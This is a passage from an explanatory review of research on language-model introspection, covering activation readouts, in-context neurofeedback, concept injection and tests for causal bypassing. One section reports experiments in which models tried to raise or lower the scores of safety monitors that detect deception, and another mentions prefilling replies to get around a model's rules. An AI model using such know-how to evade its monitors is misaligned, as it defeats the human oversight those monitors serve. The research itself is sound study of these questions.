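The effect of added text is also measurable in the hidden states. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, put a fixed instruction Q before every input p and calculated

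shift = m(Q‖p) − m(p)

Here m is the hidden state after the final layer at the last token of the input, and Q‖p is the instruction Q followed by the input p. One instruction was to decide whether an object belongs in the desert, and the inputs were 80 objects.

The hidden states with the instruction, or the shifts themselves, predicted the model's yes-or-no verdicts better than the hidden states without the instruction. For Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 0.86 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is unsurprising, since without the instruction, the text didn't call for judging whether a camel belongs in the desert.

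LeVi and colleagues then tested whether an instruction has the same effect on every input. They averaged the shift it caused in the hidden state over many inputs, then added that average to the hidden state in place of the instruction. This left at least 59% of the gap between the hidden states with and without the instruction, and 97% for an instruction about detecting malicious prompts. The average shift also changed at most 2 of 12 verdicts on neutral objects such as a piano, while a direction based on the difference between "yes" and "no" cases changed 11 or 12. So the same text can have quite different effects on different inputs, and the part of the shift that all inputs share has little effect on the verdict.

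Another version of the work is titled *An Introspective Lens for Mining Reasoning Features in Language Models*, but the researchers examine the model; it does not examine itself. The method could help in studying readouts because it can compare the shift caused by a list labelled as the model's own with the shift caused by the same list without the label. LeVi and colleagues put their text before the input, whereas the readout in the "bank" example comes after the sentence.

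### An example in log-odds

In an invented example, someone measures the probability of "riverside" with three prompts. The question alone gives 0.20. Adding the first answer and a four-word readout, labelled as coming from the model's own processing, gives 0.70. Keeping the first answer but presenting the same four words as a plain list gives 0.68.

It is useful to compare these probabilities as log-odds:

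log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor, wherever they start. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69, for instance.

| Prompt | P(riverside) | Log-odds | Shift from the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.20 | −1.39 | – |
| With the readout, labelled as the model's own | 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.23 |
| With the same words as a plain list | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.14 |

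The plain list produces about 96% of the shift (2.14 of 2.23) without referring to the model itself. The label adds only 0.09, which multiplies the odds of "riverside" by about 1.1.

The remaining 4% need not come from self-knowledge either. Labeling the list as a tool's output gives it authority and makes the prompt longer. The difference could also be chance. If the answers are sampled, the experimenter would need roughly 4,300 under each prompt for a gap between 0.70 and 0.68 to reach two standard errors. With an open model, the experimenter could read the probabilities directly, but would still need to check whether a small change in wording changes the probabilities just as much.

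The 96% figure also doesn't prove that the model ignored the label. The model could have reached 0.70 by reasoning about its own processing, even though the words without the label would have moved it almost as far through a different process. The plain-list result shows only that such reasoning isn't needed to explain most of the shift.

Real shifts may not be uniform. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) examined 384 prefixes trained to change models' verdicts on logical arguments. Adding one fixed number to every argument's score accounted for about 80–84% of the variation in the scores with a prefix. The remaining variation was substantial, so an experiment on readouts would need many sentences.

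### False feedback in people

People also change their judgements in response to false information about themselves. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male students pictures of semi-nude women while playing sounds that he said were their own heartbeats. He had prepared the sounds in advance so that the heartbeat seemed to change for some pictures and stay steady for others. The students rated the pictures that had seemed to change their heartbeat as more attractive. Students who heard the same sounds but believed they were meaningless noise did not show this preference.

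The sounds in Valins's experiment had an effect because the students were told they were their own heartbeats, whereas in the invented example the plain list changed the answer almost as much as the labeled one. But even a strong effect of the label would not show that a model knows its own states. The students believed the heartbeats were theirs, reasoned from that, and were wrong. Valins thought they had looked for attractive features in the pictures to explain their supposed reaction. A model could similarly reread "They met at the bank at noon" and find reasons to think the meeting was by a river.

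Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a related technique in 1971 called the bogus pipeline. The experimenter connects a person to an impressive machine and falsely convinces them that it can detect their true attitudes. In a study that Sigall and Richard Page published the same year, white American students described Black Americans more negatively when they believed the machine was detecting their attitudes. Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 31 studies in 1993 and found that the technique generally made people's answers less socially desirable.

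Researchers usually interpret these answers as more honest. If they are right, the machine changed, and perhaps improved, what people reported about themselves without giving them any information. Similarly, a model might answer differently because the user says that a tool has read its hidden states, regardless of what the tool's list contains.

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) ran an experiment on language models that resembles false heartbeat feedback. They let a model reason about a question, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of its reasoning. Everything before the inserted sentence was the same in both cases. The model could then keep reasoning before it answered or called a tool for help.

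Across nine open models and two tasks, the sentence expressing doubt raised the median rate of tool use by 20.6 percentage points compared with the one expressing confidence. Two larger models, from DeepSeek and MiniMax, showed differences of 53 to 70 points. Whether the statement about a model's confidence was true had little effect on whether the model followed it. Only a median of 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, judged by whether the model could answer the question without help, and random changes would have done almost as well (the median advantage was 2 points). A model that compared the sentence with its own ability should have followed it mainly when it was appropriate.

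Self-reports can change in the same way. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models' self-reports shifted when a tool's description suggested that the tool would relieve strain. Gemini and Grok still showed the effect when told to ignore that language and report only on the task's results. According to the paper, the description may have changed the models' internal states, in which case the reports could have been accurate. Even then, they would be poor evidence of how the task was going.

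### Reasoning also works by conditioning on text

A defender of the self-knowledge explanation can reply that all of a model's reasoning changes probabilities in response to text. If a user points out an arithmetic mistake and the model corrects it, the probability of the correct answer has risen because the prompt now contains the correction. We wouldn't usually say this rules out reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answers after a challenge, it often did so by working through the problem again.

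This reply is correct. Saying that p(answer | question, first answer, readout) differs from p(answer | question) describes what happened without explaining it. The added text might also have prompted the model to use more of what is in its cache, as the document about introspection did in the injection experiments. Supporting the simpler explanation requires evidence about why the probability changed, such as a finding that the words change the answer just as much without the label.

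There is also reason to doubt that a large shift would be good reasoning by the model about itself. The hidden state at "bank" depends only on the model's weights and the words up to that point, so a model that had already made full use of the sentence and its knowledge of English would learn nothing from the list about what the sentence means. Real models don't make full use of either, so the list could help one consider a reading it had neglected. But a shift of 2.23 multiplies the odds by more than nine. That would be a sound inference only if the list were over nine times as likely to appear when "bank" means the riverside as when it means a financial institution. Such a ratio is hard to justify when the list comes from an early state that the model's first answer had already taken into account.

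The same shift could be a reasonable inference about the user. People don't often paste "river, shore, water" into a conversation about a bank unless they think rivers are relevant, so a model could infer that the user means a riverbank. It could infer the same thing from a plain list of those words.

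## Experiments that give models scores or labels computed from their own activations

The words in a readout themselves hint at an answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model also treats them as evidence about itself. Several research groups have avoided this problem by showing the model a number or a bare label computed from its hidden states, such as "62" or "1", which doesn't hint at an answer the way a word like "riverside" does.

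The idea comes from neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique. In a typical study, people look at frightening images, such as pictures of spiders, while a machine records their brain activity. A computer turns the recording into a fear score and shows it to the participants, who try to lower it.

### Predicting a label

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted neurofeedback to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to learn why models can report some of their computations but not others. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly relied on a mechanism for sums near 92, but it described quite different steps when asked how it got the answer.

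Their sentences came from ETHICS, a collection of first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Each sentence received a label of 0 or 1, which they built from the model's hidden states at one layer. They averaged the hidden states across the sentence's tokens, measured how far the average pointed along a chosen direction, and compared the result with a cutoff:

s = w · h̄

label = 1 if s is above the cutoff, otherwise 0

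Here h̄ is the average hidden state and w is the direction. In an invented example with two numbers per state, w is (0.6, 0.8) and the cutoff is 0. A sentence with the average state (2, 1) gets s = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so its label is 1. A sentence with the average state (−1, 0.5) gets a score of −0.2, so its label is 0.

Ji-An and colleagues chose directions in two ways. They trained a classifier to separate moral from immoral sentences using the hidden states, and took the direction it had learned. They also used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them. Most of these components had no obvious meaning.

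The model then saw a series of labeled sentences and had to label a new one, without being told what the labels meant. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as the number of examples grew. It learned the morality direction fastest and best, and did better on high-ranking principal components than on low-ranking ones. It still fell well short of an ideal observer with full use of the hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor their hidden states, but only along a small share of the possible directions.

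### Producing a label on demand

In a second set of tasks, the model had to produce hidden states that matched a given label. After the model had seen up to 256 labelled examples, the user told it to imitate label 0 or label 1. The model wrote a new sentence in the explicit version, while in the implicit version the researchers supplied a randomly chosen sentence, so the model could change only how it processed the words.

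They measured control with Cohen's d:

d = (average s when imitating label 1 − average s when imitating label 0) / standard deviation of s

A value of 0 means that the instruction made no difference. The effects were clearly positive for the morality direction and generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models. Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push its hidden states along that direction beyond their usual range without the instruction. The implicit version produced much smaller effects, which suggests that most of the control came from the words the model wrote.

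The control was also not very specific. Prompts built around one of the high-ranking components were usually less effective at shifting that component than prompts built around other directions. This would be surprising if the model had identified the target direction and was aiming for it.

Even the implicit version could have an ordinary explanation. If a model has inferred from the examples that label 1 means kind behaviour, it will have kindness in its context when it reads the next sentence, and the hidden states for that sentence can pick this up through attention. Anthropic's researchers found a similar effect, in which the mention of citrus fruits showed up in readouts from an unrelated sentence.

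### Predicting the same labels from the text

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether the label tasks require privileged access, the first of their two conditions for introspection. Even when a researcher computes a label from hidden states, the model could guess it from the sentence.

For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers that received only the average of the sentence's token embeddings. The average contains no information about word order or context, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the classifier the same input. With the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B's own predictions. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

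For the morality direction, the researchers randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the classifier that defines the direction. The classifier still produced a definite direction in the model's hidden states, but it no longer corresponded to anything a reader would notice in the sentences. The models' accuracy fell from well above chance to close to the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the more common label.

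The first result shows that the text contains enough information for the task, and the second shows that the models do badly when the meaning of the text no longer helps. Together they are good evidence that Ji-An and colleagues' models could have succeeded by working out what kind of sentence gets a "1".

These results are weaker evidence that the models lack access to their hidden states. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels may be very hard to learn from a few hundred examples, even with access to every number. The natural comparison is a classifier trained on the hidden states themselves with the same number of examples. If that classifier also failed, the models' failure would be little evidence that they lack access.

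Ji-An and colleagues wrote that their method doesn't reveal abilities beyond those already seen when models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Its advantage, they wrote, is that it lets a researcher specify exactly which internal quantity the model has to report. The method does allow this, but the model can still reach the answer some other way.

### Labels for conflicting beliefs

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon et al., 2026) applied the label task to something closer to reasoning. The researchers gave models a question whose answer the models knew, along with false evidence for another answer. For "The capital of France is", the true answer is Paris and the false one might be Rome. A measure called belief dominance estimates how strongly the model's layers favour each answer. The researchers sorted the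 values into three groups and asked the model to predict the group after seeing 30 labelled examples.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained classifiers on the embeddings of just two names. Their input never included the false evidence or any sign that the prompt contained a conflict. Random guessing among three groups would be right a third of the time.

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
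|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, from labelled examples | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

On Llama the differences were mostly within the margin of error, while on Gemma the classifiers were clearly better. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel suspect that the classifiers detect how common a name is, since models remember facts about well-known things better and are less likely to change their answers about them. The comparison may favour the classifiers, which could train on up to half of the study's 900 examples. But if the task requires a model to inspect how it is resolving the conflict, a classifier that was never given the conflict shouldn't be able to compete at all.

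Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They kept the text the same but injected a hidden state representing the false answer, and the model's predicted labels shifted towards that answer. A model relying on the text alone should have given the same labels as before.

This shows that the labels depended on the model's internal states. However, a model estimating the label from the names "Paris" and "Rome" would also use its internal representations of those names, so injecting more of "Rome" would distort its estimate. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel make this point, and it seems right. The shift therefore doesn't show whether the model was monitoring a conflict or making an ordinary guess from the names.

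### Holding the sentence fixed

Aoki and colleagues redesigned the task in September 2026 so that the text could not reveal the target. They removed the labelled examples and told the model it was playing a game in which it had to maximise a score while always replying with the same sentence. After each reply, the user's message contained only the score.

The design follows a kind of human experiment in which people try to make a circle on a screen as large as possible without knowing which brain activity controls its size. In the version for language models, a classifier read the average hidden state of the fixed sentence and estimated the probability p that it was, for example, positive in sentiment. The researchers compared three ways of scoring:

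- reward for label 1: s₁ = 100p, rounded down
- reward for label 0: s₀ = 100 − s₁
- a random whole number from 0 to 100

If the classifier gives p = 0.62, the model sees 62 under the first rule and 38 under the second. A model that can control its hidden states should raise p under the first rule and lower it under the second. Someone who reads only the conversation sees one sentence repeated with different numbers after it, and cannot tell whether the numbers concern sentiment, morality or truth.

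Aoki and colleagues ran 50-turn sessions with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They used about 250 fixed sentences from each of three datasets, on sentiment, morality and truth, and read the hidden states at five depths. On the sentiment data at the middle layer, p rose over the session under all three rules, including the random one. The models also became more likely to call the sentence positive when asked. Without the random condition, the rise under the first rule would have looked like successful control.

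Across all the settings, some differences between the rules were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. One possible reason is that the classifiers were fairly rough, averaging 73.1% accuracy on test data, so a model that did represent the sentence more positively might not always have seen its score go up.

The models had almost no control when the sentence was fixed, which fits the view that the earlier models had succeeded through the text. It doesn't prove that view, because Aoki and colleagues also removed the examples, and a single number per turn gives a model much less to learn from.

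### A different model writes the sentences

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tests the two situations separately. A "writer" model produces the sentences, and the score is computed from the hidden states of a "subject" model. The writer can be the subject itself or another model given the same instructions and scores.

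They consider three explanations for a score that moves as instructed. The writer may have learned from the conversation which sentences score well. The subject, when it is also the writer, may have chosen its sentences using access to its own hidden states. Or the subject may have changed how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Does the subject move its own score more than an equally competent writer would? | Does the score still move if the sentence is fixed? |
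|---|---|---|
| Learning from the conversation | No | No |
| Choosing sentences by access to hidden states | Yes | No |
| Changing how the sentence is processed | No | Yes |

Baldelli and colleagues used 42 measurements to make the scores hard to guess from the text. Only six came from classifiers for a recognisable concept. Others used random directions among the lower-ranking principal components. Some used directions that a separate text model could not reconstruct from the words, and some measured how sharply the path of the hidden states turned from one token to the next. They rescaled each measurement so that nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a range of 100 points. In half of the sessions, they told the model how the score worked.

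Scores can also drift simply because a conversation gets longer, so each session had a counterpart with random scores. The researchers computed

control = (real − random, told to maximise) − (real − random, told to minimise)

If real scores raise the measurement by 3 points more than random scores do under the first instruction, and by 2 points more under the second, control is the difference, 1 point. This excludes the 2 points that appear under both instructions.

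### What survived

When writing freely, five models each served as writer and as subject, in every combination, for 168,000 sessions of 20 turns. By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores an average of 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models' average shifts were within a point of zero.

To see whether Gemma and Qwen had an advantage with their own scores, the researchers estimated how good each model was as a writer and how easily each subject's scores moved. They based this only on pairs of different models:

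expected effect = average + skill of the writer + susceptibility of the subject

Both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and neither did significantly better on itself than this formula predicts. There is therefore no evidence that they used access to their own hidden states to choose sentences. Although the measurements were meant to be hard to guess, the models could learn from the conversation which sentences scored well.

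Changed processing can't explain most of the movement in scores either. If Gemma and Qwen had raised their scores by processing sentences differently, their scores should also have risen with the writers Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B, but those two did not move any subject's scores.

A small effect remained when the sentence was fixed. Baldelli and colleagues tested ten models on 40 sentences for 30 turns, inserting the fixed sentence as the model's reply. By the end, Qwen3.5-27B showed 1.8 points of control, Qwen3.6-27B showed 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B showed 0.4. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero, including Qwen3-32B, which had shown no reliable control in Aoki and colleagues' study. Explaining how the score worked made no difference for Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.6-27B, but Gemma-4-31B showed an effect at the last turn only when given the explanation.

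So learning from the conversation explains much of the large effect, and choosing by access has no support. Changed processing still has support in three models, where the effect is about a tenth of the size or less. The models wrote nothing when they showed this smaller effect, so the scores in the prompt must have changed how they processed an unchanged sentence, and in the requested direction.

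It is not yet clear how the scores affect a model's behaviour. Random scores fluctuate more than real ones, and Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that these fluctuations affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to maximise or minimise its score. Studies on people often solve this problem by showing one participant the feedback recorded from another. The researchers considered doing something similar with models, but replaying a session's own scores would reproduce the session exactly, and using scores from a session with another sentence would mean choosing that sentence arbitrarily. They don't claim that the effect is introspection.

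The remaining experiments used safety monitors, which are classifiers that read hidden states to detect things like deception. Eight models had to repeat sentences that a monitor would flag while trying to raise or lower the monitor's score. Qwen3.5-27B achieved about one point of control, by raising the score, and only when it hadn't been told what the monitor detected. No model lowered the scores on average. Letting the models reason first made the results noisier and produced no lasting control.

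### Correct reports that bypass the state

The label experiments illustrate a general problem that Morris and Plunkett (2025) named causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. A report bypasses a state if it describes the state correctly but doesn't depend on it. In Ji-An and colleagues' task, a sentence about comforting a baby may push the hidden state along the morality direction and also lead the model to recognise a kind act. The model correctly answers "1", but it might have given the same answer if someone had changed the hidden state's position along that direction without affecting the recognition.

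Morris and Plunkett focused mainly on experiments that change a model's state and then check whether its report changes too. For example, a model trained to take risks may describe itself as risk-seeking, but the training may have given it the preference and, separately, a stored belief about itself. In that case, the model would still call itself risk-seeking if the preference disappeared. The same problem arises in Lindsey's imagined case, where stimulating a model's neurons makes it say "love" and so completes a true report.

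They proposed finding a change to the state that couldn't plausibly produce a correct report by any other path. They argued that Lindsey's experiments come close when the model only has to say whether an injection took place, since the injected concept has nothing to do with injections. In an edit to their post, they conceded that even this may not be safe. The injection in the belief-dominance study is less convincing by this test, because adding "Rome" can easily change an answer about how strongly the model favours Rome.

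Showing that the hidden state contains the information needed for a correct report doesn't help either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. Early in the model's training, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the hidden state at the point of the answer 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even then, as Rubin and colleagues acknowledge, the model may not have been using the same information as the classifier.

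They also summarise a study by Tang and colleagues, *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection* (2026). It found that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on other information correlated with the signal, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance. This is probably because a model can learn from ordinary examples to use any clue that predicts the right answer. In an intervention, researchers change the signal but not the text, so the signal predicts the right answer better than clues in the text do. Because this training teaches a skill, the model's success wouldn't show that untrained models can do the same.

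A model can also report what a displayed readout says without using the hidden state it describes. If someone changes the hidden state at "bank" but leaves the old word list in the prompt, and the model still reports a river, its report doesn't depend on that state. None of the label or score experiments has run this test with a worded readout.

### From scores to words

Baldelli and colleagues' comparison between writers is easy to apply here, since another model can receive the same sentence and list of words. The comparison with random scores also applies. In the monitor experiments, scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. So if a user repeats "They met at the bank at noon" later in the conversation and runs the tool again, a different list may reflect the longer conversation rather than a response to the first list.

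Aoki and colleagues' main safeguard is that a score doesn't reveal what it measures. This is lost when the readout is a list of words, because anyone who reads "river, shore, water, money" in the conversation can tell what was measured. Words can also carry far more information. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, while four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 66, and the explanations from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders are paragraphs long.

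The tasks also differ. Ji-An and colleagues' models had to label a new sentence, and the later experiments required models to change their hidden states. In the "bank" example, the tool supplies the description and the model only has to respond. Poor results with scores therefore don't show that a model couldn't use a readout in words. A model might fail to learn what a score refers to, or be unable to change the state behind it, and still be able to judge whether "river" fits what it had computed.

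Words may even make that judgement easier, since models did best on the direction with a clear meaning. But such a direction is also the easiest for a model to guess from the text, and a model could likewise easily guess "river" when the sentence contains "bank".

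## Whether models can check a statement about their internal state against the state itself

In the "bank" example, a model that relies on the text route would accept an invented list such as "loan, cashier, vault" as readily as the real "river, shore, water, money". A model that could compare each list with what it had computed at "bank" might accept only the real one. Telling the lists apart in this way would be much better evidence of self-knowledge than a changed answer, and it could also help the model detect a faulty tool.

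To check a readout against its earlier internal state, a model has to compare the readout with information about that state, and this information has to reach the answer directly rather than through the readout's text. Researchers have tested whether the information reaches the answer much more than whether the model makes the comparison. They usually inject a concept, so that they know what the hidden states contain, and then ask the model about it.

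### Disowning a word

One of Lindsey's experiments comes close to testing whether models can check a statement about their internal state against the state itself. He gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but he wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". (Text that a user places in a model's reply is called a prefill.) He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

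The models could have worked this out from the text, since "bread" is an odd response to an unrelated sentence. So Lindsey ran the test again and injected a vector for "bread" into the hidden states before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 was now less likely to disown the word, and it made up reasons why bread had come to mind. The text of the conversation was the same in both versions, so the difference in the model's answers came from the hidden states.

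Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and he also injected unrelated concepts to check whether any disturbance would produce the effect. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The answer therefore depended on whether the matching concept was present before the prefilled word.

This is good evidence that a model can use its earlier states to judge a claim about itself, here that it meant to say "bread". How it does so is less clear. It might consult a stored intention or work out afresh how likely "bread" was, using states that the injection had made more bread-like. Lindsey describes these as two ends of a range. The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model. The model could still copy out the original sentence with the injection there, so the injection hadn't simply overwritten the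 text.

The result may not carry over to readouts. Users often prefill a model's responses to get around its rules, and Anthropic trains Claude to resist this, so Claude may have learned a skill specific to prefills. The vector also came from states in which the model was about to talk about bread, whereas "river" in a readout at the word "bank" might be only an association, not a word the model planned to say.

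### Noticing an injected concept

In Lindsey's best-known experiment, the model has no claim to judge. He told it that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words:

v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

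He added a multiple of this vector to the hidden states at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply:

h′ = h + αv

A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own words.

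With 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer (about two-thirds of the way through the model) and the best injection strength (α = 2). In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported an injected thought, so their true false alarm rate is probably below 3%. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms.

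A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore much more informative than a "no". If half the trials contain an injection and the model notices 20% of the injections, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. If models are this unreliable at checking readouts, we have little reason to trust a list just because a model doesn't object to it.

Even in successful trials, the experiment verified only that the model detected the injected thought and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 also called one injected thought "overly intense", a detail it may have made up.

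### Does injection just make the model say "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But when he asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, and only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

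*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar objection by Godet, who tested Mistral-22B. Injections raised the score for "yes" about as much for the question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for a question about injections. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the most detailed controls in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, testing Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. They found little general bias towards "yes" on simple questions. But when they worded other questions like the one about injections, Qwen gave many false answers. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. With a strong injection at one layer,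 it reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

At that layer, Qwen reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it reported any of these other things, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it was doing more than saying "yes". That seems right, but they had focused on layers where Qwen seldom reported injections in another model, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the ones about hands and the cow.

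Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, though they stopped the injection before asking their question. Injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on plain factual questions. On questions that people often get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", the change reached 25.8 points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injections. With some prompts, the probability changed more on the confusing questions than on the question about injections. Injections may have the largest side effects where a model is already unsure, and models are presumably unsure about their own hidden states.

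Macar and colleagues have a good argument against the simplest version of the objection, which is that a vector triggers detection only by pushing the model towards "yes". If that were true, the opposite vector should push it towards "no". They subtracted the vector for one easily detected concept from the vector for another and injected the result in both directions. For 23.3% of these pairs, Gemma 3 27B detected the injection in both directions.

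A bias towards "yes" therefore explains some reports of injections, perhaps all of them at certain layers, but it can't explain the whole effect.

### Noticing that something is there, but not what

A model has to know what a hidden state was about to check "river" against it. Lederman and Mahowald found that the models did worst at this. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%.

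Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 3,542 were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, rather than the near misses, such as "lake" for "river", that we would expect if they had partial access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance but not its content, and that the correct names appear because the injection makes a model talk about the concept. In line with this, Qwen named the right concept far less often when the injection stopped before the reply began.

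Another test by Lederman and Mahowald resembles a displayed readout. They replaced the model's usual reply to the instructions, "Ok," with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." Without an injection, neither model reported one, so the out-of-place word alone did not cause false alarms. With an injection, the visible word raised Qwen's rate of naming the concept correctly by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detecting the injection by up to 11.4.

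A readout could work the same way, by supplying a name for something the model has noticed but can't identify. In this test, though, the visible word always matched the injected concept. We don't know whether the models would have rejected "Bread" if the injected concept had been "ocean", as they would need to do to detect a false readout.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more evidence that the content of an injected concept can reach a model's later processing. They injected one of nine concepts, then stopped and asked the model to pick a number from a list of all nine. They shuffled the list between trials and applied the logit lens just before the model's output. With the best prompt, the lens gave the right number 99.9% of the time for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the predicted numbers carried 1.66 bits of information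 about which concept had been injected, compared with about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect identification.

Lederman and Mahowald object that this test doesn't distinguish between a model recognising a concept and an injection merely making that concept more probable. The objection has some merit, because traces of "death" in the cache could make that entry on the list stand out without the model representing anything about its own states. Still, the reply was a number, so a higher probability of saying "death" would not by itself produce it. The model had to connect a stored state with an item in a displayed list, which is a large part of checking a readout. However, the figure of 1.66 bits comes from the best of 24 prompts, and some of the information was lost in the last layers, before the model answered.

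### Mistaking odd text for an injection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a different objection. In Lindsey's design, a trial is either normal or has an injection, so a model can do well just by detecting that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel therefore added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, in which they left the model's hidden states alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

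The researchers first let the models choose only between an injected thought and no intervention. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely gave false alarms on normal trials and detected a fair share of injections, much as Claude had. But they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections, understandably, since they had no option to report a manipulated prompt. When the researchers added that option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen3-32B favoured "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also did fairly well with two options and failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything, even with two options.

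The researchers conclude that these models may be detecting general irregularity. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two interventions apart. A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues supports the irregularity explanation. Their model detected injections about as well when the prompt wrongly said that someone had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't identify the kind of change.

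One reply is that noticing an irregularity inside the network is already a form of introspection, even if the model can't say what caused it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) take this view in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't simply a translation of it into words. Whether they are right depends on how strictly one defines introspection.

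The other reply is that some models can separate text from injected content. Lindsey injected a word such as "bread" into the hidden states for an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models he tested did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The open models in the gaslight test might be worse at this. But separating a sentence from an unrelated concept is easier than telling whether a focus on bread came from the prompt or from an injection.

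The gaslight result matters for readouts because a readout is text that puts a concept into the model's hidden states. Once the model has read "river, shore, water", its current states will represent rivers, regardless of what it computed at "bank". A model that can't trace where a concept came from might find rivers in its current states and confirm the readout. To check the readout properly, it would have to use its state from before it read those words.

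### The prompt affects what a model reports

In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the explanatory document raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. In a logit lens analysis, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% a few layers before the model's last layer and then fell sharply.

The choice of document mattered less than this suggests. The researchers combined six documents with four ways of describing the injection. Accuracy was the average of the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%. The explanatory document with an accurate description scored about 70%. The highest score, 84%, came from meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether a concept seemed "particularly salient".

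The explanatory document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its score with the accurate description from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with the document. A user's explanation of what a readout is could therefore help one model use its earlier states and mislead another.

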